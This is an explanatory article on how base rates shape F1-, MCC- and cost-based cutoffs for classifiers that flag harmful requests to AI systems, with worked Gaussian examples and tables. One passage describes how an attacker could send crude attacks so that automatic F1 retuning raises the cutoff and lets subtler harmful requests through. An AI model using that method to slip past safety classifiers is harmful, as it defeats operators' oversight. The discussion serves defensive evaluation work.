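# Choosing cutoffs for classifiers of rare harm: how F1, MCC and cost-based thresholds depend on the base rate

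## Scores, cutoffs and base rates

A misuse classifier is a model that scores the requests people send to an AI system, or the system's replies. A higher score means that the text is more likely to be harmful. The operator picks a cutoff (or threshold), and the classifier flags everything that scores above it. Some systems then refuse to answer, while others queue the conversation for a human reviewer. A lower cutoff catches more of the harmful requests but also flags more of the harmless ones. Since the scores of the two groups nearly always overlap, no cutoff eliminates both kinds of error, and the operator needs some rule for balancing them.

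The trade-off gets harder when harm is rare. The base rate, or prevalence, written π, is the share of all requests that are actually harmful. Several measures of classifier performance depend on it, and a cutoff chosen to maximise one of them, such as F1, changes when the base rate changes.

Accounts of how the cutoff moves as harm gets rarer can seem to contradict each other because people state cutoffs on different scales. There are three: the classifier's raw score, the probability that a request is harmful, and the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a harmful request is to get a given score than a benign one. As harm gets rarer, a cutoff can fall on the probability scale while it rises on the other two. If one author writes that rare harm calls for a lower cutoff, another writes that it calls for a higher one, and neither names the scale, a reader can't tell that both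 mean the same cutoff.

### What a classifier puts out

Iris Content Guard, which Reflection AI released in November 2026, gives each request or reply 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. By default it flags an item if any score reaches 0.5. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) call this cutoff a starting point and tell users to choose their own cutoffs using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

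Other services return a verdict along with the scores. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, shows the output for a single frame of a war film. The service flags the frame for violence, with a score of 0.86, but not for graphic violence, with a score of 0.38. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so users who have built their own rules on the scores may need to recalibrate those rules when the model changes.

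A score does not have to start out between 0 and 1. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input while the model runs, and its first output is typically a logit, a number with no upper or lower limit. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses a logistic function to convert its probe's logit to a score between 0 and 1. This keeps the requests in the same order, so a cutoff on the logit and the matching cutoff on the converted score flag the same requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares the probe's score with a threshold τ. If the score exceeds τ, the system can run a mitigation instead of continuing with its answer.

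Some classifiers give the operator few useful cutoffs to choose from. When Ovalle and colleagues derived scores from the verdicts of prompted reasoning models, the scores clustered near 0 and 1. A cutoff high enough to avoid flagging benign requests also missed many of the harmful ones.

### A worked example

Take an invented classifier whose scores on benign requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0, while its scores on harmful requests follow one with mean 3. Both have standard deviation 1. This is a good detector: draw one harmful and one benign request at random, and the harmful one scores higher about 98 times in 100. Live traffic is 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, so π is 1 in 10,000. (That figure is an assumption, picked for round numbers; what operators have measured is a separate question.)

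In *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, Holzmann and Klar (2024) study the same kind of model, two normal distributions with equal spread, because it is about the cleanest case there is. If a rule for choosing cutoffs goes wrong here, messy data can't be the reason.

Now set the cutoff at 2.5. That is half a standard deviation below the harmful mean, so 69% of harmful requests score above it. It is also two and a half standard deviations above the benign mean, and only 0.62% of benign requests get that far. Every request falls into one of four groups:

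| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 69 true positives (TP) | 31 false negatives (FN) |
| Benign | 6,209 false positives (FP) | 993,691 true negatives (TN) |

All the usual measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (true positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.69 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.0062 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.011 |
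| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all requests | 0.0063 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.022 |
| F-beta | (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP) | 0.052 for β = 2 |
| Jaccard index | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 0.011 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TN + FN)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)) | 0.087 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. Here precision is about 1%, so a reviewer would open about ninety harmless conversations for each harmful one.

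F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or twice their product divided by their sum. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two values, so F1 is near 0.02 here even though recall is 0.69. F-beta adds a parameter, β, that gives recall more weight when it is above 1 and precision more weight when it is below 1. The Jaccard index equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it rises and falls with F1, and the same cutoff maximises both.

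MCC is the correlation coefficient between the true labels and the flags, each coded as 0 or 1. It is 1 for perfect flagging, 0 for flagging at random, and undefined if the classifier flags nothing. Unlike F1, it depends on the number of true negatives. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, show this by holding true positives at 90 and false positives and false negatives at 10 each, and raising true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stays at 0.900 while MCC rises from −0.100 to 0.899.

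The table leaves out plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, because a classifier that never flags anything would score 99.99%, higher than the 99.4% achieved with the cutoff at 2.5. People use F1 and MCC largely to avoid this problem.

### One cutoff on three scales

The 2.5 in the example is a raw score, and to anyone who does not know this particular classifier it means nothing. The likelihood ratio translates it. Dividing the height of the harmful curve at score s by the height of the benign curve gives

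exp(−(s − 3)²/2) / exp(−s²/2) = exp(3s − 4.5).

At s = 1.5, halfway between the two means, the likelihood ratio is 1, so harmful and benign requests are equally likely to produce that score. At s = 2.5, the ratio is e³, or about 20. A likelihood ratio used as a cutoff is written δ, so a cutoff at s = 2.5 corresponds to δ = 20. It flags a request if a harmful request is at least 20 times as likely as a benign one to produce its score.

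The third scale is the calibrated probability. A score p is calibrated if a fraction p of the requests that receive it are harmful. To get from the likelihood ratio to the probability, one has to bring in the base rate. Bayes' rule does this most simply in odds: the odds that a request is harmful, once its score is known, are the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio. For a cutoff t on the probability scale, this means

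t / (1 − t) = π / (1 − π) × δ,

and, turned round,

δ = (1 − π) / π × t / (1 − t).

With π at 1 in 10,000, the cutoff δ = 20 becomes t = 0.002, and a request scoring 2.5 has a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful. With the same classifier and cutoff, a request scoring 2.5 has a 95% chance of being harmful in a test set where half the requests are harmful.

The scales can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose an operator uses a raw cutoff of 2.5 on the balanced test set, then raises it to 3.5 for live traffic to reduce false alarms. This raises δ from 20 to about 400 but lowers t from 0.95 to 0.04. Holzmann and Klar found the same pattern in simulated data when they looked for the cutoff that maximises F-beta with β = 1.5. As they cut the positive class from 30% of cases to 1%, the best cutoff became stricter on the likelihood-ratio scale, rising from 0.78 to 10.9, and recall fell from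 87% to 43%, even though the best probability cutoff fell from 0.250 to 0.099. The safer scale for comparing cutoffs across base rates is δ, because it is enough to determine a given detector's recall, while t determines recall only in combination with π.

A classifier can rank cases well and still give poorly calibrated probabilities, so a score between 0 and 1 is not automatically a probability. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares classifiers by their expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between the probability a model gives and the share of cases that turn out positive. Two safety classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, were among the strongest at telling safe from unsafe text, but their probabilities were less reliable than their accuracy would suggest.

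A well-calibrated score is calibrated only for some base rate, usually that of the training data. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*, trained a network to predict which lung nodules are malignant, using 679 nodules, 357 of them malignant. It classified about 75% of the nodules correctly, with similar error rates for malignant and benign ones. In a screening programme where one nodule in a hundred is malignant, the natural cutoff of 0.5 would call back almost one person in four. Misuse classifiers face the same problem. Alfano and colleagues gave harmful and benign stretches of conversation equal weight in training, so if their probe's output is a probability at all, it refers to a mix that is half harmful. A calibrated score of 0.95 in such a mix corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19, which gives a 0.19% probability of harm at a base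 rate of 1 in 10,000.

Le Folgoc and colleagues object to correcting for a false base rate by moving the cutoff after training. They argue that a model trained under a false rate may learn the wrong associations, and they build the true rate into the training itself. Their argument is a reason to doubt the scores, but the conversion through δ is exact if the scores were calibrated for the training mix and harmful and benign requests each look the same in live traffic as they did in training.

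### What the base rate changes

Recall depends only on the harmful requests and the false positive rate only on the benign ones, so changing the proportions of the mix leaves both alone. Precision, F1 and MCC combine the two groups, and they do change. Here is the invented classifier, with its cutoff fixed at 2.5, on a million requests at four base rates:

| Base rate | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 | MCC |
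|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 345,731 | 3,105 | 0.69 | 0.0062 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 1 in 100 | 6,915 | 6,148 | 0.69 | 0.0062 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 691 | 6,203 | 0.69 | 0.0062 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69 | 6,209 | 0.69 | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.087 |

Baygin and colleagues sorted 22 measures this way and found that 11 of them change when only the base rate changes. All of this assumes that the requests within each group stay the same, which may not be true of real traffic. Ovalle and colleagues caution that false positive rates on production data may differ from those on their benchmark.

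The collapse of precision follows from one line of arithmetic:

right flags / wrong flags = π / (1 − π) × recall / false positive rate.

In the example, recall is about 111 times the false positive rate, but multiplying that ratio by the prior odds of 1/9,999 gives odds of only about 1 to 90 that a flag is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate must fall to roughly the base rate π times recall, which here is below 1 in 10,000.

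Axelsson (1999) described this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper's example is a hypothetical site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine. Axelsson expected that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them.

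*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's precision on three pools of data. Precision averaged 0.955 in the two pools where positives were common. In the third, where about one case in ten was positive, it was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that Bayes' rule had predicted.

In a study funded by ImproveIT Solutions, Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and bullying. On a balanced set of English messages about social engineering, the service caught 92.5% of the harmful cases and flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones, for a precision of 95.7%. If only one message in a hundred were harmful, precision at the same two rates would be about 18%, with a cautious lower bound of 8% that Tuzhykov calculates to allow for the small sample. The harmless cases in the test were hard by design, so the service might well flag everyday harmless messages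 less often.

For a given base rate, the flag rate limits how high precision can be. The Anthropic safeguard in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05% of production queries, far less than the 0.63% that the invented classifier flags. If 1 query in 10,000 were harmful, at most one refusal in five could be correct, even if the safeguard caught every harmful query.

Precision is also an average over all requests above the cutoff, including those with very high scores, so a request right at the cutoff is less likely to be harmful than the average flagged request. In the example, one in 91 flagged requests is harmful, but only one in 500 of those that score almost exactly 2.5. If an operator lowers the cutoff slightly, about one in 500 of the newly flagged requests will be harmful.

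## Choosing the cutoff that maximises F1

A common way to pick a cutoff is to try every possible one on a labelled set of requests and keep the one with the highest F1. This avoids having to state how much worse a missed harmful request is than a false alarm. F1 still gives the two errors a relative weight, which changes with the base rate and is derived in the section on costs. When harm is rare enough, even a good detector misses most of it at the F1-maximising cutoff.

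### Half of the best F1

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out where this cutoff lies. Suppose the operator has already decided which requests to flag, except in one narrow band of scores. The band contains a harmful requests and b benign ones, and TP, FP and FN count the requests outside it. If the operator leaves the band unflagged, its harmful requests become misses:

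F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN + a).

If the operator flags the band, they become catches, and the b benign requests become false alarms:

F1 = 2(TP + a) / (2TP + 2a + FP + FN + b).

Cross-multiplying and cancelling shows that flagging gives the higher F1 when

a / b > TP / (TP + FP + FN + a).

Now let the band shrink. The a on the right becomes negligible next to the other counts, which leaves the Jaccard index, J. The left side is the odds that a request with this score is harmful. So the best rule flags a request when its odds of harm exceed the Jaccard index of that same rule, written J*:

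π / (1 − π) × δ = J* at the cutoff.

If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the odds at a cutoff t are t / (1 − t). Setting these equal to J* and using J = F1 / (2 − F1) gives

t = F* / 2,

where F* is the highest F1 that any cutoff can reach with this classifier on this traffic.

A quicker way to see this is to write F1 as 2TP divided by the sum of the number of harmful requests (TP + FN) and the number of flags (TP + FP). Flagging one more request, with probability p of being harmful, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 if 2p is more than F1, just as a new mark raises a student's average if it is above that average. So the extra flag raises F1 if p is more than half of F1.

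On calibrated probabilities, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 the detector can achieve. F1 can't exceed 1, so the best cutoff can't exceed 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only if the detector makes no mistakes. For any detector that does make mistakes, the default cutoff of 0.5 that many classifiers ship with is therefore too strict for F1 when the probabilities are calibrated for the traffic in question.

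Zhao, Edakunni and colleagues derived an optimal cutoff for the F-score in *Beyond Fano's Inequality* (2013). *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) gives a shorter derivation, setting the derivative of F1 to zero to show that the best cutoff is half the maximum achievable F1. In *Consistent Binary Classification with Generalized Performance Metrics*, Koyejo, Natarajan and colleagues cover a family of measures that includes F-beta. The best cutoff for F-beta is the highest achievable F-beta divided by 1 + β², so it is at most 0.2 when β = 2.

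All this assumes that the best rule is a cutoff in the first place, rather than, say, flagging two separate ranges of scores. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) contains a proof that it is. With r for recall and q for the false positive rate,

F1 = 2πr / (π(1 + r) + (1 − π)q),

which rises with r and falls with q. Among all rules with a given recall, a cutoff on the likelihood ratio has the lowest false positive rate, so no other rule can have a higher F1.

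On the likelihood-ratio scale, the half-of-F1 rule becomes

δ = (1 − π) / π × F* / (2 − F*).

The first factor is the odds against harm, which grow without limit as harm gets rarer. The second is J*, which shrinks. Whether the cutoff gets stricter depends on which changes faster. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with cost-based cutoffs, where a constant replaces J* and the classifier's performance on the rest of the traffic doesn't affect the cutoff.

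### Finding the cutoff in practice

With labelled data, you can find the best cutoff without any theory by sorting the requests from highest score to lowest and calculating F1 with the cutoff after each one. For example, if seven requests, in order of score, are harmful, benign, harmful, benign, benign, benign and harmful, F1 after each one is 0.50, 0.40, 0.67, 0.57, 0.50, 0.44 and 0.60, so the best cutoff comes after the third. Because F1 goes up and down, a search that only moves towards higher F1 can get stuck, so it is safer to check every position. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues note in *Online F-Measure Optimization* that the time this takes grows only as N log N for N requests, which is roughly the time needed to sort them.

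The sweep works on raw scores as well as on probabilities. Ye, Chai and colleagues proved in *Optimizing F-Measures* (2012) that the classifier only needs to rank requests in the same order as their true probabilities of harm. Koyejo and colleagues recommend fitting the classifier on one part of the labelled data and choosing the cutoff on the other, and they proved that this approaches the best possible F1 as the data grow. At low base rates, this method may need a lot of data. In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026), the average gain in F1 from tuning peaked at 0.12 and fell to 0.04 once there were more than a hundred negatives per positive, plausibly because the tuning sets held too few positives (discussed in the section on measurement).

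With calibrated probabilities, the operator can find the cutoff without any labels. Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, uses the fact that the best cutoff is the only value of t that solves

average of max(0, p − t) = t × π,

where the average runs over all requests. As t rises from 0 to 1, the left side falls from π to 0 while the right side rises from 0 to π, so they cross exactly once. The average of the probabilities estimates π, and repeatedly halving the interval that contains the crossing soon locates it.

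This method is fragile when harm is rare. Chzhen's bound on the error in the cutoff is roughly the average error in the probabilities divided by the base rate, π. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an average error of 1 in 100,000 could move the cutoff by as much as 0.1. Chzhen's guarantees also assume that the base rate stays above some fixed positive number.

A third method is to guess a cutoff, compute F1 there, use half of that F1 as the next guess, and repeat. In the running example with two normal curves and 1% of requests harmful, a first guess of t = 0.50 catches 49% of harmful requests and gives an F1 of 0.606, so the next guess is 0.303. F1 there is 0.632, and the guesses settle at half of that, 0.316.

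The guesses converge because no cutoff has an F1 above F*, so every guess after the first is at most F*/2. When a guess t is below F*/2, the left side of Chzhen's equation is larger than the right, which rearranges to F1(t)/2 > t. Each guess is therefore higher than the last until it reaches F*/2. Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that the method also converges when the classifier handles requests one at a time and always sets the cutoff to half of the F1 so far. But this version needs the true label of every request after the decision. A misuse team that reviews only flagged conversations never learns how many harmful ones it missed, so it can't compute F1 from its reviews.

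### The cutoff as harm gets rarer

The table gives the F1-maximising cutoff for the running example at five base rates.

| Base rate | Best F1 | Probability cutoff | Likelihood-ratio cutoff δ | Raw cutoff | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 1.46 | 94% | 7.3% | 93% |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 6.3 | 2.12 | 81% | 1.7% | 84% |
| 1% | 0.63 | 0.32 | 46 | 2.77 | 59% | 0.28% | 68% |
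| 0.1% | 0.41 | 0.21 | 258 | 3.35 | 36% | 0.040% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 1,244 | 3.88 | 19% | 0.0053% | 26% |

The probability cutoff falls from 0.47 to 0.11 while the other two rise, and recall drops from 94% to 19%. Between base rates of 10% and 0.01%, the odds of harm before seeing the score fall by a factor of about 1,100, but J* falls by a factor of less than 6. The likelihood ratio δ therefore has to rise by a factor of nearly 200 to make up the difference.

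The detector is the same in every row, so recall falls from 81% to 19% only because the cutoff is retuned for F1 as harm gets rarer. An operator who sees this fall may wrongly conclude that the classifier has got worse. At a base rate of 0.01%, the old raw cutoff of 2.12 would still catch 81% of the harmful requests, but it would also flag 1.7% of the benign ones, and F1 would be close to zero.

Holzmann and Klar showed that, with two normal distributions of equal spread, the best δ for F1 tends to infinity as π tends to 0, so recall tends to 0. For means three standard deviations apart, as in the running example, they put the best δ at about 20,000 when one request in a million is harmful, which corresponds to a recall of under 4%. With a better detector, recall still falls towards 0, but at lower base rates. The next table, which draws on their figures, shows recall at the F1-maximising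 cutoff for detectors of different quality.

| Distance between the means | How often a harmful request outscores a benign one | Recall at π = 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 45% | 14% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 92% | 62% | 32% | 13% | 5% |
| 3 | 98% | 81% | 59% | 36% | 19% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 93% | 82% | 66% | 48% |

When 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, an operator who chooses the cutoff that maximises F1 will miss about half of the harmful requests, even with a detector that ranks a harmful request above a benign one 998 times in 1,000.

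Giving more weight to recall helps only a little. For means two standard deviations apart, replacing F1 with F-beta at β = 1.5 raises recall from 32% to 41% at a base rate of 1%, and from 5% to 7% at 0.01%. Holzmann and Klar's simulation from the previous section did not include F1 (β = 1), but it included a value on either side. Recall halved for β = 1.5 and fell from 61% to 18% for β = 0.5.

It happens with real data too. Holzmann and Klar took records of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom had fallen seriously behind on a debt, and made these cases rarer by randomly discarding four fifths of them. For a random forest, a standard type of classifier, the F1-maximising probability cutoff fell from 0.220 to 0.126, and recall fell from 50% to 21%. Recall also fell by more than half for the two other classifiers they tried.

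In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), also about credit risk, the F1-maximising cutoff rose as defaults got rarer, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71. This seems to be the opposite result because the cutoffs are on a different scale. The scores stayed the same while the mix of cases changed, so the cutoffs behave like the raw cutoffs in the first table, which also rise. The 0.71 cutoff is a sign of this, because the best cutoff could not be above 0.5 if the probabilities were calibrated for the mix in question.

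### Why recall collapses, and when it doesn't

F1 has a reputation for the opposite fault. Lipton and colleagues proved that if a classifier has no information at all, the way to maximise its expected F1 is to flag everything. Such a classifier gives every request the same probability, π. If the operator flags c requests out of n, about cπ of them will be harmful, so

F1 = 2cπ / (nπ + c).

F1 keeps rising with c until c = n. The half-of-F1 rule gives the same answer. Flagging everything has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), so the cutoff is π / (1 + π). This is less than π, the probability of every request, so every request is flagged. In Chzhen's example, every request has a probability of 1/2 and the best cutoff is 1/3, so the classifier flags them all.

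So tuning for F1 can lead to flagging almost nothing or to flagging everything, and both results are correct. To reconcile them, put the formula for the Jaccard index, πr / (π + (1 − π)q), into the condition for the best cutoff:

δ = (1 − π)r / (π + (1 − π)q).

Suppose the cutoff stays fixed while harm becomes very rare. The right side then approaches r/q, recall divided by the false positive rate. This is the likelihood ratio of the flagged requests as a group, whereas δ is the likelihood ratio of a request right at the cutoff. If some flagged requests are more suspicious than those at the cutoff, the group's ratio is higher than δ, so the two sides don't match and raising the cutoff increases F1. In the running example, at a raw cutoff of 2.5, δ is 20 but r/q is 111. Raising the cutoff never makes the two ratios equal, because there is always a higher score with a higher likelihood ratio.

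As harm gets rarer, then, the F1-maximising rule retreats to the requests with the highest likelihood ratio the classifier can produce. What that does to recall depends on how many harmful requests are up there:

- With two normal curves of equal spread, the likelihood ratio has no highest value. The cutoff keeps rising, and recall goes to zero.
- If a classifier answers only yes or no, all its "yes" requests share the highest ratio, so there is nowhere further to retreat. Turn the running example into such a classifier by fixing the verdict at a raw score of 2.5, and its recall stays at 69% however rare harm becomes. Precision collapses instead, as it did in the previous section.
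- If a classifier has no information, every request has a likelihood ratio of 1. They all tie for the highest, and the rule flags them all.

Many real classifiers are somewhere in between. Suppose 40% of harmful requests and one benign request in 1,000 get the top score, giving it a likelihood ratio of 400, and every other score has a lower ratio. Tuning for F1 on enough data then can't push recall below 40%, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 4% of the flags would be correct. The prompted reasoning models in the previous section, whose scores clustered near 0 and 1, probably behave more like this than like a pair of smooth curves. Before worrying about drift, an operator could check whether the likelihood ratio levels off at the top of the scale, although this is hard to measure with few harmful examples.

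With smooth scores, a little information is enough to stop the F1-maximising cutoff from flagging everything, so this is less of a danger than the theorem might suggest. Suppose the mean scores of harmful and benign requests are only half a standard deviation apart, so that a harmful request outscores a benign one just 64% of the time. When 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, Holzmann and Klar's figures put the best δ at 4.4. Few harmful requests reach that cutoff, so recall is about 0.3%. Tuning for F1 therefore makes this nearly useless classifier flag hardly any traffic, even though it would make a completely useless one flag everything.

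### Balanced test sets and live traffic

Developers often build test sets with about as many harmful requests as benign ones, because a random sample of live traffic would contain hardly any harmful ones. If they tune for F1 on such a set, the classifier's performance at launch depends on what they carry over from the tuning. The three versions of the running example below use a million live requests, 100 of them harmful.

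| How the operator chose the cutoff | Raw cutoff | Harmful requests caught | Benign requests flagged | F1 on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on a half-harmful set, raw score kept | 1.46 | 94 | about 72,800 | 0.003 |
| Tuned at the live base rate | 3.88 | 19 | 53 | 0.22 |
| Tuned on a half-harmful set, probability of 0.47 kept after recalibrating for live traffic | 4.53 | 6 | 3 | 0.12 |

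The balanced tuning had a precision of 93% and a recall of 94% on its own test set. On live traffic, it flags 7% of benign requests, and only about one flag in 775 is correct. With so few correct flags, human review would be impractical, and refusing flagged requests automatically would mean refusing one benign request in 14.

An operator who sees this may retune the cutoff on data with the live mix. F1 then rises from 0.003 to 0.22 and false alarms fall from 72,800 to 53, but 81 of the 100 harmful requests now get through. Although retuning is the right way to maximise F1, the result may be worse for safety than the mistake it corrected. Both cutoffs come from applying the same formula to different mixtures, and nobody decided whether avoiding the false alarms was worth the extra misses.

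The third row is easy to produce by accident. A developer tunes on the balanced set and finds a best probability cutoff of 0.47, then later sensibly recalibrates the scores to the live base rate but leaves the cutoff unchanged. On the new scale, 0.47 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 8,750, and the classifier catches 6 in 100 harmful requests.

*Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) gives a measured example of the first row's problem. It tests models that look for signs of bad practice in the scripts that automate software builds. On the balanced benchmark, at a cutoff of 0.5, the model Jev 1.13 found 72.5% of the problems and raised false alarms on 9.5% of the clean cases, so 88% of its alerts were correct. If only one case in ten had a problem, about 46% of its alerts would be correct at the same two rates. On a set of older scripts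 where 31.5% of cases had a problem, precision would have been 77.9% at those rates, but the observed precision was 71.7% because false alarms were also more frequent there. Cutoffs tuned for F1 on the benchmark lowered F1 on this outside data.

Ye and colleagues ran a more artificial test. They tuned a cutoff for F1 on data that were half positive, then applied it to a test set containing only cases more likely to be negative than positive. F1 was 21%. When they instead chose which cases to flag based on the probabilities in the test set itself, F1 rose to 38%. Both runs used the true probabilities, so the loss came entirely from keeping the old cutoff.

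### How one request's fate depends on the others

F* depends on the traffic as a whole, so the cutoff F*/2 does too. The best rule for F1 may therefore flag one request but not another with the same probability of harm, if the two are in different batches. Lipton and colleagues call this the "batch observation". Their example is an item with a probability of 0.1. If every other item in the batch has a lower probability, the best rule flags it because it is the item most likely to be positive. If there are many other items and they all have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the cutoff is close to 1/3, so the rule does not flag the item.

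If the labels in a finite batch are independent of one another, flagging the k requests most likely to be harmful, for some k, maximises expected F1. Ye and colleagues cite David Lewis's 1995 proof of this result. The best k depends on the probabilities of all the requests in the batch, so you can't decide whether to flag a request from its own probability alone.

This seems reasonable for choosing search results but odd for detecting misuse. In the running example, suppose a request has a 20% chance of being harmful. On a service where 1% of traffic is harmful, the cutoff is 0.32 and the classifier doesn't flag the request. On a service where 0.01% is harmful, the cutoff is 0.11 and it does. Yet the request is equally likely to do damage on both services, and the damage would presumably be just as bad.

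Choosing the cutoff that maximises F1 also opens a way to attack the system. The running example at 1 in 10,000 has 100 harmful requests. Suppose we add 1,000 crude attacks that the classifier recognises with near certainty. The best F1 jumps from 0.22 to 0.95, because most of the harm is now easy to catch. The best cutoff therefore rises from 0.11 to 0.48, and the classifier catches 6 of the original 100 instead of 19. If the operator retunes automatically on recent traffic, someone could send crude attacks on purpose to get subtler ones through, and the operator would see F1 improve.

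A similar problem arises when one system scores many categories. Lipton and colleagues built a classifier that assigns medical subject headings, a list of 26,853 index terms, to biomedical articles. They chose a cutoff for each term to maximise macro F1, the plain average of the F1 values for all the terms. The model compressed its input to save time, which probably removed the few words that would have been informative for some rare terms. When a score carries no information, flagging everything maximises F1, so the system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The cutoff for "Platypus" was 0.00023, half its best F1 of 0.00047, while the cutoff for "Humans" was 0.458.

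When they instead maximised micro F1, which pools the counts for all terms into a single score, they saw nothing strange in the predictions. But rare terms hardly affect the pooled score. If the classifier's score for a rare term is uninformative, the best choice under micro F1 is never to assign that term. A misuse classifier with a separate score for each category of harm, such as the 14 categories of Iris Content Guard, could flag its rarest category far too often or never, depending on which average its developers chose. An F1 of 0.0005 is obvious when results are listed by category but hard to notice in an average.

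## What MCC, balanced accuracy and repaired metrics do instead

The argument used to find the F1-maximising cutoff works for almost any metric built from the four confusion-matrix counts. It gives a formula for each metric's best δ, which shows whether the cutoff shifts as harm gets rarer. The cutoff for MCC shifts, and at realistic base rates a good detector tuned for MCC catches even less harm than one tuned for F1. Balanced accuracy keeps the same cutoff but produces a great many false alarms. Adding a constant to MCC or F1 limits the shift, but someone has to choose the constant.

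### The cutoff for any metric

Take a metric that rises with recall, r, and falls as the false positive rate, q, rises. Suppose an operator flags one more narrow band of scores, which holds a small fraction a of all harmful requests and a small fraction b of all benign ones. Recall goes up by a and the false positive rate by b. If a small rise in recall adds m_r to the metric per unit, and a small rise in the false positive rate takes away m_q per unit, flagging the band pays when

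a × m_r > b × m_q, that is, a / b > m_q / m_r.

The left side is the likelihood ratio of the band. So the best rule flags every request whose likelihood ratio is above

δ = m_q / m_r

and no request below it. The two m's are the metric's partial derivatives, measured at the best rule itself, and their ratio is an exchange rate: how much extra recall makes up for a slightly higher false positive rate. For F1 it works out to (1 − π)r / (π + (1 − π)q), as in the previous section.

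Holzmann and Klar prove the theorem in this form. Koyejo and colleagues gave an earlier version on the probability scale, for metrics that divide one weighted sum of the four counts by another. For recall alone, their formula sensibly sets the best cutoff at 0, which flags everything. For precision alone, the best cutoff is the highest precision the detector can reach, so the rule flags only the requests most likely to be harmful. They also checked the formula on an artificial problem with ten possible inputs by trying all 1,024 ways of flagging them.

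MCC falls outside that family because it contains a square root, but Singh and Khim's theorem in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* covers it. The theorem requires only that correcting an error never lowers the metric, and it assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. Under such weak assumptions, the best rule may have to flag requests exactly at the cutoff at random, with some fixed probability. In a simple case of their example, every input gets the same score and the metric is the number of true positives times the number of true negatives. Flagging everything or nothing makes the metric zero, while flagging half at random does not. Hardly any requests land exactly on the cutoff when scores vary smoothly, but ties could be a large share of traffic if the classifier gives only a handful of distinct scores.

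The theorem describes the best rule only when one exists. For example, when the scores of the two classes follow normal curves, Yule's Q (a measure of association) keeps rising towards 1 as the cutoff rises, so no cutoff is best. The equation for δ still has a solution, δ = 1, but Holzmann and Klar show that it is the worst cutoff. Trying every cutoff on labelled data is safer than solving the equation.

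To use the formula, an operator can measure recall on a sample of harmful requests and the false positive rate on a separate sample of benign ones, each of any size, and then enter the two rates and the base rate of live traffic into it.

### Why MCC behaves like F1

In terms of r, q and π,

MCC = √(π(1 − π)) × (r − q) / √(g(1 − g)),

where g is the flag rate, πr + (1 − π)q. The theorem then gives

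δ = [r + q − 2rq − π(r − q)(2r − 1)] / [2q(1 − q) + π(r − q)(1 − 2q)].

When harm and false alarms are both rare, this is close to r / (2q + πr). The matching approximation for F1 is r / (q + π).

The formulas are similar because, when nearly all requests are true negatives, MCC is almost exactly the geometric mean of precision and recall (the square root of their product), while F1 is their harmonic mean. With the running example's cutoff at 2.5 and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision is 0.011 and recall is 0.69, so their geometric mean is 0.087, the same as the MCC in the first section's table. Once true negatives are plentiful, adding more hardly changes MCC, although people often prefer it to F1 because it takes true negatives into account.

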